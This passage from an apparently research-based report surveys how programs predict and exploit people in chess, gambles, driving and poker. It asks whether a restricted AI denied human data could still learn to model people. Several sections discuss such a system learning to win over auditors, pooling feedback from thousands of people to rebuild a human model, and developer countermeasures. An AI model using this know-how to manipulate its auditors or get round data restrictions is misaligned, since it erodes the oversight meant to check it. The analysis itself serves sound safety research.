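A player has over 30 legal moves on average, so a random guess would be right about 3 percent of the time. Leela, trained through self-play, matched the human move 46 percent of the time, and Maia, trained on human games, did so about seven percentage points more often. Leela therefore achieved roughly six sevenths of Maia's improvement over random guessing without training on human games. This comparison favors self-play, though, because predicting an obvious recapture counts the same as predicting a typical mistake.

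The lack of human data matters most for predicting mistakes. An early version of Leela plays badly, but not in the way beginners do, and it matched only about a quarter of their moves. Each version of Leela was about equally accurate for players of all ratings, so the strongest version also predicted weak players best. Each Maia, by contrast, did best with players close to the rating it had trained on. In chess, unlike in small matrix games, a program that progresses from random moves to mastery apparently doesn't play anything like weaker people along the way.

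Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained a separate network to predict whether a person was about to blunder (make a move that lowers their chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points). It learned from 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, and did significantly better than the other methods they tried. This kind of prediction would help someone exploit a player, and self-play doesn't provide it.

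*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for human habits in Maia's choices. The researchers had Maia and Leela play as a team against Stockfish, choosing at random which program's recommendation to follow on each move, and compared the recommendations. Maia recommended more captures and checks than Leela, as people are said to prefer. The results were mixed for a supposed human reluctance to retreat or to play along the edges of the board, and Leela recommended more moves along the edges. Maia therefore picked up at least some habits that Leela, a self-play program, lacks.

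### How far prediction has come

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor, Maia-3, which matched 57.1 percent of human moves. This figure is not comparable with Leela's 46 percent, because the test used different games. The programs below were all tested on the same 884,049 positions from fast online games.

| Program | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
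| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

On equal terms, human-move prediction improved by 5.5 points in about six years. Allie treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text. GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, predicted human moves better than the original Maia. It had the advantage of seeing the earlier moves, which Maia did not see in this test, and its training text presumably included records of many games. Developers who wanted to keep human chess out of a system would evidently have to check its general training text as well as its chess data.

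Earlier moves help predict a person's next move because people make plans. Maia-3 became substantially more accurate when it was given the previous seven positions as well as the current one, but giving it 31 previous positions brought no significant further gain. This history is of little use to an engine looking for the best move, because the current position contains nearly everything it needs.

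The network design behind Maia-3 can also make a chess engine stronger. Monroe and colleagues put the same design into Leela, trained it on self-play games, and raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 64 percent against the previous version. Whether the design predicts people or beats other engines depends mostly on whether it is trained on human games or self-play games.

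No program will predict close to 100 percent of human moves. *Maia-2* (2024) points out that even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position. Some of the 43 percent of moves that Maia-3 misses therefore can't be predicted from the position and the players' ratings, and nobody knows how many. For the same reason, researchers also report perplexity, which measures how much probability a program gave to the moves people chose. A perplexity of 4.5 means the program was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.5 equally likely moves.

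Each of the nine Maia networks learned from 12 million human games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that the same number of self-play games is enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. They used 12 million because that many games were available, so the figure is not an estimate of the minimum needed.

### Twenty games from one person

Predicting a particular player's moves is a different problem from predicting those of the average player with the same rating. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) took a trained Maia and continued its training on the games of one person at a time. Accuracy rose by more than four percentage points on average, for mistakes as well as good moves, although the researchers had expected individual differences to be too faint to help. Given 100 games by one of 400 players, the personal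 models could also identify the player 98 percent of the time. They could identify players from their mistakes alone, which suggests that people make errors in regular and individual ways.

However, the method needed thousands of games per person. With 1,000 games it made the predictions worse, and improvement appeared only at about 5,000, which would take a typical player around 1,000 hours. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the requirement to 20 games with a program called Maia4All. It works as follows:

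1. It starts with Maia-2, which has already learned from a large population. Maia-2 represents each of 11 rating bands by a list of numbers that adjusts its predictions.
2. The researchers pick "prototype" players from every band who have played a lot, give each one a separate list, and continue training the whole network on their games. The network learns how individuals of similar strength differ.
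3. A second network looks at a new player's few games and finds the prototypes whose play is most similar. The average of their lists, weighted by similarity, becomes the new player's starting list.
4. Training on the new player's games then adjusts only this list and leaves the rest of the network alone.

| Method | With 20 games | With 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, without personal data | 51.5% | 51.5% |
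| Maia-2, adjusted directly to the player | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Maia4All, starting from the player's rating | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| Maia4All, starting from similar players | 53.2% | 53.7% |

Twenty games, or about 800 positions, were enough to pick out a player from 1,100 prototypes 89 percent of the time. But accuracy rose by only 1.8 points, less than half the gain that McIlroy-Young and colleagues obtained with much larger personal records.

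When Tang and colleagues skipped the prototypes (second row of the table), the 20 games improved predictions by less than half a point, and 500 games hardly helped more. The preparation could use up to about 2.75 million games, from 1,100 prototypes with up to about 2,500 games each, on top of Maia-2's training data. The result therefore means that a system that already has a good model of people in general can fit it to a new person from very few games, not that a system could learn to predict people from 20 games alone. For a restricted system, the population model is the part that takes the most data, and withholding it would also make the 20 games far less useful.

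A model trained on a player's games against other people can help predict how that player will play a particular opponent. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) trained models of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, without any of the games the eight had played against each other. He then had the models play each other 10,000 times per pair and compared the results with 1,609 real games. One way of personalizing the models mainly brought the proportions of wins, draws and losses closer to those in the real games, and another mainly improved the choice of openings. With the second method, of the 40,320 possible ways to assign the models to the eight players, the correct one matched the real openings best. The agreement was only partial, and the models had help from Stockfish, which discouraged poor moves.

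### Data simulated from psychological theories

Few activities leave as many records as chess. By contrast, a psychology competition on how people choose between gambles may have fewer than a hundred problems. In a typical problem, people choose between a sure $0 and an even chance of winning or losing $100. Most prefer the sure $0, although both options are worth the same on average.

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, made up for the shortage of data by using a theory called BEAST. The theory estimates how much more one gamble is worth than the other on average, then adds the effects of four tendencies. People sometimes assume the worst outcome, treat all outcomes as equally likely, pay attention mainly to whether they will gain or lose, or try to avoid immediate regret. Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 new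 problems, used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each option, and trained a network to reproduce those predictions. They then fine-tuned the network on real people's choices.

They tested the method on the problems from a 2015 prediction competition. The errors below are square roots of the published average squared errors, so they roughly measure how far each method's predictions were from the percentage of people who chose an option.

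| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Network trained only on the human choices | 27 points |
| BEAST by itself | 10 points |
| Winner of the competition | 9 points |
| Network trained on BEAST's answers, then on human choices | 7 points |

The network that lacked the theory did terribly, though it had the same human data. To find out how much data the theory could replace, Bourgin and colleagues then collected choices on 13,006 problems. When they used 1 percent of the training portion, or about 100 problems, teaching the network BEAST before the human data reduced its typical error from about 20 points to 13. With 4 percent, that network outperformed every non-neural method trained on the whole portion. The benefit of learning BEAST first shrank as the human data grew, and with the full set both networks were off by about 9.7 points. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, because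 an average of only 16 people faced each problem.

According to *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a network with no built-in theory predicted people's choices better than every existing psychological theory once it was trained on all of a data set of over 10,000 pairs of gambles. A theory is therefore most valuable when records are scarce, and developers of a restricted system would be trying to make them scarce.

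A network trained on BEAST's answers has a human model in the sense used here, even though no person made any of the 100,000 simulated choices and a computer can produce as many more as anyone wants. Psychologists built BEAST to reproduce the ways people had departed from rational choice in decades of experiments, so its answers give the network information about how people choose. A program might invent a rule such as "assume the worst" by itself, but it could not determine on its own that people follow this rule rather than another, or how much weight they give it.

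Expected value is different, because anyone can derive it from probabilities and payoffs. A useful test is whether someone had to watch people to find a rule or set its numbers. If so, the rule carries information about people, even when the training files contain only simulations. This makes the restriction harder to enforce, because a filter that removed every recorded human choice would still let through a theory written as a short piece of code.

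### Thirty minutes of driving

None of these chess studies tested how much a program that already plays well by itself would gain from a small sample of human games. Research on driving comes closer. A driving program trained by self-play can learn to reach its destination without crashing into copies of itself, but nothing prevents it from learning habits that would alarm people, such as driving on the wrong side of the road or squeezing through narrow gaps.

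*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) calls its solution spiced self-play. The simulator uses nine-second traffic scenes recorded by cars from the self-driving company Waymo. A program gets 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The reward contains nothing about lanes, speed or courtesy.

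In the first stage, the researchers train a policy by behavioral cloning on 200 scenes totaling 30 minutes. They copy only the Waymo car, driven by an expert human, because its recorded path is the most accurate. The trained policy completes only 37 percent of scenes among recorded traffic without colliding or leaving the road.

In the second stage, a new policy learns by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Training minimizes

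L(π) + λ · KL(τ ‖ π),

where L is the usual reinforcement learning loss, τ is the cloned policy, and the penalty is an average over the situations that the new policy π actually gets into. The strength λ is 0.075. This is a form of human regularization like piKL's in Diplomacy, except that the two policies have changed places in the KL term.

The order matters because only the driving version forces the program to keep some probability on everything the human drivers do. Suppose the cloned policy waits 90 percent of the time at a certain kind of gap and goes 10 percent of the time. piKL's version gives a driver that always waits a penalty of only log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. Under the driving version, the penalty grows without limit as the driver's chance of going approaches zero. The reward can still make the program strongly prefer one option.

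Cornelisse and colleagues tested the program in 10,000 new scenes. It controlled one car in each, while all the other road users followed their recorded paths. An at-fault collision is one that the program's car caused.

| Human driving data | Method | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Scenes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
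| 10 minutes | Spiced self-play | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | Spiced self-play | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | Spiced self-play | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | Spiced self-play | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 30 minutes | Imitation | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| 52 days | Imitation | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of recorded human driving reduced the program's at-fault collisions by two thirds. The program also caused fewer than an advanced imitation program that had learned from 52 days of driving, about 2,500 times as much. More data brought no clear further reduction. Similarity among Waymo's recordings doesn't seem to explain why 30 minutes is enough. If it did, 30 minutes should have been enough for the imitation program too, but that program caused collisions in one scene out of eight.

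The at-fault figures overstate the overall benefit. The program with 30 minutes of data left the road more than twice as often as the one with none, so both completed almost exactly the same share of scenes. Ten minutes of data did more harm than good by most measures. At-fault collisions fell from 2.1 to 1.4 percent, a change not much larger than the margins of error, but total collisions rose from 2.7 to 3.9 percent and the program completed fewer scenes. A clone based on so few scenes is probably wrong in many situations, and the penalty makes the new policy copy some of its mistakes.

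Some of the extra collisions may come from the test itself. A recorded car can't brake, so it will run into a slower car in front of it, which is not the program's fault. The human data made the program slower, and with the penalty it took an average of 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for plain self-play. Collisions that were not the program's fault rose from 0.6 percent without human data to 2.5 percent with ten minutes of it, and were 1.3 percent with 30 minutes.

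#### What the human data changed

The self-play driver took roughly the route a person would take, but much too fast. Its position differed from the recorded human path by an average of 13.3 meters along the direction of travel, but only 2.4 meters to the side. Human data reduced these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 meters. It also made collisions less severe. Of the collisions that plain self-play caused, 23 percent involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, the point at which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With human data, only 2 percent did.

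Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the hurry to reinforcement learning, which counts a reward for less the later it comes, so a program gains by arriving early. Human drivers want to arrive on time, but usually not as fast as physically possible. A designer could reduce the hurry without any recordings, for example by penalizing harsh acceleration. The researchers deliberately kept the plain self-play program's reward simple and left such terms out. That keeps the experiment clean, but it makes human data look more valuable than it would in a comparison with a carefully designed reward.

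GIGAFLOW takes the second approach. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) introduced this driver, which was trained by self-play without human demonstrations. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, GIGAFLOW needed nine individually tuned reward terms and random variation in the simulated conditions to drive naturally and cautiously. Their main comparison doesn't include GIGAFLOW, so it can't show which approach produces better driving among people.

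For restricted systems, the two approaches differ less than they seem. GIGAFLOW's designers had to know what natural driving looks like to tune the rewards toward it, so their choices built knowledge of people into the system, as reward shaping did in OpenAI Five. Half an hour of recordings supplies similar knowledge with less work. GIGAFLOW shows that a system can learn to drive well without recorded demonstrations, but not that it can do so without any information about people.

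#### The same half hour two years earlier

An earlier study, *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024), also used 30 minutes of demonstrations and a penalty for straying from them. Its simulator was much slower, so the program practiced for only about 140 million steps, all in 200 scenes. In new scenes with recorded traffic, it collided 14.65 percent of the time, compared with 27.30 percent for one trained by self-play without human data.

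The later program, with the same amount of human driving data and over 140 times as much practice, collided in 2.0 percent of scenes. The collision rate for self-play without human data fell even more in absolute terms, from 27.3 to 2.7 percent. The two tests are not fully comparable, because the earlier one put the program in control of a random car and the later one always used the Waymo car. But the difference is so large that most of the improvement must have come from better simulation and more practice. As in chess, most of the program's ability came from generic skill, and human data added a smaller correction.

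### What the driving results leave out

Replayed drivers do not react to the program. If it cuts in front of one, the recorded driver does not brake, and if it waits, no driver yields in response. Much of the difficulty of driving among people comes from this kind of mutual adjustment. Cornelisse and colleagues also used simple rule-based cars, which slow down for a vehicle ahead but are not human drivers either. They describe moving from simulation to real roads as an open question.

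A program can also do well on recorded traffic by adapting to it during training. When the researchers trained programs directly against replayed drivers, at-fault collisions fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 percent, lower than with spiced self-play. But the same programs did worse than spiced self-play when copies of the same program drove every car in the scene. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the at-fault rate of spiced self-play rose from 0.7 percent to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent, though some of those collisions were practically unavoidable.

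Even the program in the row marked "None" had some human information. Its roads came from real maps, and every road user started where a real one had started and aimed for where that one was nine seconds later. With up to 50,000 scenes, these starting points and destinations summarize as much as 125 hours of traffic. They show a program where people tend to be and where they want to go, so it only has to work out the few seconds in between. The 30 minutes therefore covers only the recorded actions that the program imitated, not all the human information it received.

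The study mainly measured coordination, but Waymo has a separate score for how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded human traffic. Plain self-play scored 0.680, spiced self-play 0.725 and the imitation program 0.755. Thirty minutes of human data made a self-play driver easier to share a road with, but more data didn't raise the score of spiced self-play any further. The imitation program moved most like people, yet it caused more collisions than spiced self-play and completed far fewer scenes. The Hanabi challenge showed the same reversal between predicting people and coordinating with them.

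### When a little data is enough

Thirty minutes of driving consist of about 18,000 recorded steps, and 20 chess games of about 800 positions. In each case, the sample could be this small because something else had already provided nearly all of what was needed to predict human behavior. These numbers are therefore weaker evidence than they first seem against the premise that developers could withhold the human data that matters.

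In driving, the task itself narrowed the choices. A program that must reach a given spot on a given road without hitting anything has few sensible options, and it can learn what they are by practicing alone. It then needs human data mostly to learn which of those options people prefer, such as how fast to go and when to wait, and that takes little information. In chess, many reasonable moves remain even after a program has learned which ones are good, and the choice among them depends on details of the position. Positions also rarely repeat. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that by the tenth move of each player, fewer than 10 percent of the positions in one part of a player's games also appear in another. A program therefore can't look up what people did in most of these positions and has to generalize from a much larger sample. Maia4All managed with 20 games only because its population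 model had already generalized from such a sample.

A restricted system would have no population model, so the first kind of help is the one to worry about. It depends on being able to practice the task without people, which is possible for driving because a simulator can supply roads, cars and crashes. Practicing how to win over an auditor seems much harder, because someone would have to write a simulated auditor. Unless that simulation already contained a good deal of knowledge about real auditors, the system would learn to persuade only the simulation. Manipulation therefore probably takes far more human data than driving, but nobody has measured how much.

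## Programs that learn an opponent during play, tested on simulated players

A program with no prior model of people can start with many guesses about how an opponent might play, then give more weight to the guesses that fit what it observes. Researchers have studied this mostly in small poker games against other programs, because they can then calculate exactly how much the program could have won.

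### Updating the odds

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player is either unbiased or picks rock 40 percent of the time and the other moves 30 percent each. A rock is 1.2 times as likely from the biased player as from the unbiased one, and any other move is 0.9 times as likely. By Bayes' rule, a program should multiply the odds of bias by 1.2 after every rock and by 0.9 after every other move. After 200 rounds with 80 rocks, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.2<sup>80</sup> × 0.9<sup>120</sup>, or about 7.

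A simple count needs about as many rounds. Over n rounds, an unbiased player's share of rocks has a standard error of √(2/(9n)), and the biased player's expected share is 1/15 higher. That difference reaches a threshold of two standard errors when n = 4 × (2/9) × 15² = 200. After 200 rounds, the biased player's count still falls below the threshold about half the time, and detecting four in five biased players takes about 410 rounds. The required number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the bias. The expected difference reaches two standard errors after 32 rounds for someone who picks rock half the time, but after about 1,600 for someone who picks it 35.7 percent of the time, the average in Wang and colleagues' student data.

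Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, which they first presented in 2005, apply the same rule to poker. There are far too many possible poker strategies to list, so their program works with a sample:

1. Before the match, it draws 1,000 complete strategies from a prior, a probability distribution over the ways an opponent might play.
2. When a hand ends with both players showing their cards, it multiplies each strategy's weight by the probability that this strategy would have made the opponent's choices with those cards.
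3. When a hand ends with a fold, the opponent's cards stay hidden. The program then adds up that probability over all the cards the opponent could have held, and multiplies the weight by the sum.
4. Before the next hand, it calculates a response to the weighted strategies.

The weight of a strategy β after a number of hands is therefore proportional to

prior(β) × Π<sub>shown hands</sub> P(actions | cards, β) × Π<sub>folded hands</sub> Σ<sub>cards</sub> P(actions | cards, β).

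The probabilities of the deal and of the program's own choices cancel because they are the same for every candidate. In the last step, the program can play the best response to the whole weighted set or to the single most likely strategy. It can also pick one strategy at random, in proportion to the weights, and play the best response to that. Picking at random makes the program less likely to get stuck on an early mistake.

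Southey and colleagues tested all three versions in Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and two betting rounds. Matches lasted 200 hands, because a person might not play many more. All three won more than an equilibrium player did, and two of them had settled on a response within ten hands. However, the researchers drew each opponent from the same prior that the program used, and they call this the best possible scenario for their method. In full Texas hold'em, also against opponents drawn from the prior, the method did little better than Vexbot, an older program that only counts how often its opponent takes each action.

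### Folded hands and situations that never arise

In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, a fold hides the opponent's card and with it some information about how the opponent plays. Suppose the program holds the 3 and bets, so the opponent is equally likely to hold the 1 or the 2. A sound opponent always folds the 1 and folds the 2 two thirds of the time, so it folds with probability 5/6. A timid opponent always folds. Each fold therefore multiplies the odds that the opponent is timid by 1.2. If the program could see the folded card, a 2 would multiply those odds by 1.5 and a 1 would leave them unchanged. The loss of information is small here, but a fold in Texas hold'em can conceal any of more than a thousand pairs of cards.

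A program learns even less about situations that never arise. One equilibrium strategy for the first player in Kuhn poker never opens with a bet, so a program that follows it will not find out how the opponent responds to one. Another equilibrium strategy is just as safe but always bets with the 3, the highest card, and bets a third of the time with the 1, the lowest. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) found that some equilibrium strategies reveal an opponent's play faster than others, so a program can explore without giving up the safety of equilibrium play. Even in this small game, it was impractical to learn to exploit an opponent fully within a few hands, but the program could soon do better than equilibrium play.

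Failing to explore can also make a mistake permanent. Southey and colleagues report that Vexbot's opponent model could predict that the opponent always had a winning hand. Vexbot then folded, so it never saw the cards that would have corrected the model.

*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) uses rock-paper-scissors to demonstrate another flaw of working from a fixed sample of strategies. Suppose the program has three candidate strategies, which pick rock 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. Its model of the opponent is always a weighted average of the three, so it will never predict more than 50 percent rock, even after a million rounds against someone who plays rock 80 percent of the time.

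The method can fail even when some average of the candidates matches the opponent exactly. In Ganzfried's second example, the opponent is unbiased, and so is the plain average of these candidates:

| Candidate's chances of rock, paper, scissors | Product of the three |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.032 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.030 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.018 |

An unbiased opponent plays each move about once every three rounds, so over three rounds the program multiplies each candidate's weight by the product of the probabilities that candidate gives the three moves. In that time the first candidate's weight grows by about 7 percent relative to the second's, and it eventually has practically all the weight. The program then predicts that its opponent will avoid rock, so it plays scissors every round. This gains nothing on average against an unbiased player and would lose heavily to anyone who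 noticed.

Ganzfried's solution is to search all possible strategies for the most probable one, which standard optimization methods can do efficiently if the prior has a suitable form. He proves that the result approaches a fixed opponent's true strategy as long as the program keeps making observations that distinguish between strategies. Always playing the best response to the current model doesn't guarantee such observations. In tests in Kuhn poker against 100 random opponents, the new method was winning 0.573 chips per hand after 3,000 hands, out of a possible 0.576. The sampling methods won most of that too, between 0.537 and 0.557, although their models never become quite correct. The best equilibrium strategy won 0.173. The sampling methods had only ten candidates each, and more would probably have narrowed their gap to the new method.

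### What a prior adds

All the modeling programs in Ganzfried's test did better than equilibrium play from the first hand, before they had any data on their opponent. That early advantage came from the prior, which correctly described the population of opponents.

A prior about people would help in the same way. In the example with 80 rocks in 200 rounds, the evidence multiplied the odds of bias by 7. The probability that this player has the bias is then 44 percent if one player in ten has it, and 98 percent if nine in ten do. In the second case, the program could sensibly have started playing more paper in the first round. One can also express a prior as a number of observations. Suppose people's rock rates average 36 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Knowing this is roughly equivalent to having already watched a new player for 90 rounds.

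In larger games, a prior is useful mainly because it lets a program apply what it learns in one situation to others. A Texas hold'em player almost never faces the same situation twice, so separate counts for each one would stay near zero. Southey and colleagues had an expert describe a player with five numbers, including how often the player bluffs and folds compared with a sound player. Five more numbers describe how the player expects the opponent to play. One revealed bluff then changes the program's predictions for many other situations. Southey and colleagues suggest that records of human poker could supply better priors. A restricted system would have no such records, though an expert's numbers may already contain some knowledge of how people play.

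### How far to trust the model

A best response to a model can lose heavily if the model is wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, modeled seven poker programs and calculated a counter-strategy to each. The counter-strategy to a weak program called A60 won 2.17 small bets per hand from it, nearly three times what A60 would have lost by always folding, but lost to all the other programs in the test. A60 beat every counter-strategy designed for another program, although it lost 0.093 small bets per hand to a program playing close to equilibrium.

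Their alternative, the restricted Nash response, assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the program most. If m is the model, the program chooses the strategy x that maximizes

p · u(x, m) + (1 − p) · min over y of u(x, y),

where u is the program's average winnings and y can be any strategy. With p = 0 this gives an equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it gives the best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that, for any p above zero, no strategy with the same worst case or a better one earns more against the model.

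Solving the formula for the player who picks rock 40 percent of the time gives three possible responses:

| p | Response | Average gain if the model is right | Average result in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5/6 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 5/6 to 20/21 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | +0.067 | −0.333 |
| Above 20/21 | Always paper | +0.1 | −1 |

The middle response keeps two thirds of the profit with a third of the risk. Playing rock occasionally protects the program against an opponent who switches to scissors. In poker, a restricted response to A60 won 582 from A60, over six times what near-equilibrium play won, and the programs that beat the restricted response did so only slightly. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) later let p vary between situations, so that a program can rely on its model in some and remain cautious in others.

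Johanson and colleagues typically built these models from 5 million hands per opponent and needed at least 1 million for reasonable results, which is more than a person could play.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a different limit, under which a program risks only what it has won through its opponent's mistakes, not through luck. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability, and wins a point. If it then risks that point on a predictable move, an opponent who anticipates the move takes the point back. The first round averages zero, and the program wins it a third of the time. If it plays safely after a draw or a loss, it therefore loses a third of a point on average over the two rounds.

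In rock-paper-scissors, a program that follows this rule never builds up winnings it may risk, because equilibrium play earns nothing there. In Kuhn poker, it can build up winnings if the opponent calls bets with a card that can't win, but not if the opponent is merely timid. The program can therefore exploit subtler habits only after the opponent blunders.

#### Checking an exploit before using it

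In Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), a program calculates the risk of each counter-strategy before playing it. The program counts the opponent's actions in 12 kinds of situation. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when the entire confidence interval lies more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows. It builds a model from these deviations and calculates restricted responses for various values of p. It then calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against each complete strategy, and rejects any strategy that could lose more than a fixed budget. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's profit, but it can't raise the average loss above the budget.

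They tested it in Leduc hold'em against 24 scripted opponents, in 800-hand matches. The gains below are in chips per hand, averaged over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain over equilibrium play | Most a perfect opponent could win from it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted response with a budget of 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the same model, half the time | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Best response with full knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

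The program earned almost as much within its budget as the riskier method did, but both earned less than a fifth of what they could have with full knowledge. In another test, an opponent first showed an obvious weakness and then switched to the perfect reply. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand, while the same program without a budget lost 1.25.

The main obstacle was the amount of evidence the program needed. Half of the scripted opponents deviated a little in many situations, as Li and Huang say people naturally do, and had no glaring fault. The program exploited one of these 12 opponents in matches of 800 hands, five in matches of 2,400 and seven in matches of 5,000. It needs on the order of 1,000 observations to detect that an opponent does something 28 percent of the time instead of 10. It needs that many because it monitors 30 frequencies throughout the match and accepts only a 5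 percent chance of any false alarm. The figure of 200 rounds for rock-paper-scissors assumes that a program checks once for one particular habit.

Programs can also calculate the worst case exactly only in games small enough to solve. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, point out that safe exploitation has succeeded in small games whose equilibrium is typically known in advance, while no-limit hold'em is too large for the methods that compute an equilibrium. In any case, these guarantees protect only the program, which can still exploit a person whose weakness it has correctly identified.

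### Networks that learn how to model

The methods so far follow rules that people wrote for updating a model. A neural network can instead learn how to model others by observing many of them in training. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict what artificial agents moving around a small grid would do next. One part of the network summarized an agent's past behavior, and another tracked its current behavior. The network could adjust its predictions to a new agent after a few examples of that agent's behavior. It also learned to predict that an agent with limited vision would head for an object's old location if the object had moved while out of the agent's sight. Psychologists use a similar test to see whether children understand that others can hold false beliefs.

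The network made predictions but did not use them to play. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trained one network to predict an opponent's actions and play against it in Leduc hold'em. The network was first trained to imitate equilibrium play and to predict the actions of 50 invented opponents. It then learned to depart from equilibrium toward the best response, and to do so more against weaker opponents. During a match it receives a running record of how often its opponent folds, calls and raises in different situations.

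Caen and colleagues tested StratFormer against six types of invented opponent, each in a mild and a strong version. It won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player dealt the same cards. Much of that came from one extremely aggressive opponent, against whom it gained 0.821. Without this opponent, the average is 0.041. StratFormer did worse than the equilibrium player against four of the twelve opponents, by as much as 0.171 per hand against one who called somewhat too often. Caen and colleagues think it bluffed too much against a player who rarely folds, and conclude that an accurate model is not enough if the program can't act on it well.

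The design of the opponents favored modeling over equilibrium play. Caen and colleagues created them by changing how often the equilibrium strategy chooses each action, but only in situations where it already mixes several. An equilibrium player gains nothing from these changes, just as it gains nothing from timid folding in Kuhn poker, and in this test it roughly broke even against all twelve opponents. It would probably do better against people, who also make outright mistakes.

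AlphaExploitem, the poker program that reads the record of earlier hands, gives a cleaner measure of how much observing an opponent helps. Murgoci and colleagues tested the same trained network with and without that record. In Leduc hold'em, hiding the record reduced winnings from 1.10 to 0.54 big blinds per hand against the kinds of scripted opponent used in training, and from 1.16 to 0.52 against unfamiliar ones. In Kuhn poker, where a single hand reveals little, winnings against the training opponents fell from 0.38 to 0.09.

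However, the unfamiliar opponents were fairly similar to the familiar ones. For instance, one training opponent raises 95 percent of the time, and one of the new ones raises 75 percent. Murgoci and colleagues based the training opponents on styles that poker players recognize in one another, such as the "maniac", who raises almost constantly, and the "calling station", who calls everything. The program therefore contains some knowledge of people, even though it was given no recorded human hands.

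### From invented opponents to people

Almost all the opponents in these tests kept to one strategy throughout a match, which Southey and colleagues admit is unrealistic. People get tired or bored and change how they play. A program can benefit from finding a habit only if the habit lasts long enough to exploit afterward. If someone picks rock 40 percent of the time for 100 rounds and then stops, a simple count usually can't establish the habit before it ends. A program can give more weight to recent rounds, but then it has fewer observations to rely on. Bard and Bowling (2007) tried a method that keeps many guesses about the opponent and lets each one change over time, in *Particle Filtering for Dynamic Agent Modelling in Simplified Poker*.

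People also react when they keep losing. The adaptive opponents in Li and Huang's study responded perfectly, so they are a good test of whether a program can avoid large losses but a poor imitation of a person. A person might notice the exploitation late, overcorrect, or start a new habit that is just as predictable. A program might learn to provoke such reactions. Fixed opponents don't react, so tests on them could underestimate how much a program could exploit people.

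In other ways the tests probably overestimate it. Many of the simulated opponents are far more extreme than an ordinary player, and a program can tell within a few hands that an opponent raises 95 percent of the time. The researchers also choose how the simulated opponents differ, and may give the program the measurements that reveal those differences. StratFormer tracks how often its opponents fold, call and raise, and its test opponents differ in those same frequencies. The students who played rock-paper-scissors against Wang and colleagues' program were predictable mainly in the order of their moves, which a record of overall frequencies would miss.

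The results therefore weaken the premise that a restricted system cannot learn about people by interacting with them, at least where people make large, steady mistakes and the system gets plenty of feedback. Audits seem to offer much less feedback. An auditor who rejects a design without explanation reveals about as little as a poker player who folds. If auditors approved one style of presentation 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent, a system would need about 200 verdicts on each to detect the difference at two standard errors. One auditor might take years to provide those verdicts.

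A system that deals with thousands of people could collect as many verdicts in a day by pooling them. Most of the programs described here start over with each opponent, but their methods don't require this, and Libratus combined its four opponents' bets when it looked for gaps in its own strategy. Pooled observations would give a restricted system a prior about people in general, which is the knowledge its developers had tried to withhold. Developers could make this harder by erasing what the system has learned from each person before it meets the next, and by limiting how much feedback each person gives.

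## Programs that learned to exploit people

People change how they play more than most simulated opponents do, but programs have exploited them since the 1950s. In different experiments, programs started with anything from no information about people to hundreds of thousands of recorded responses.

### The penny-matching machines

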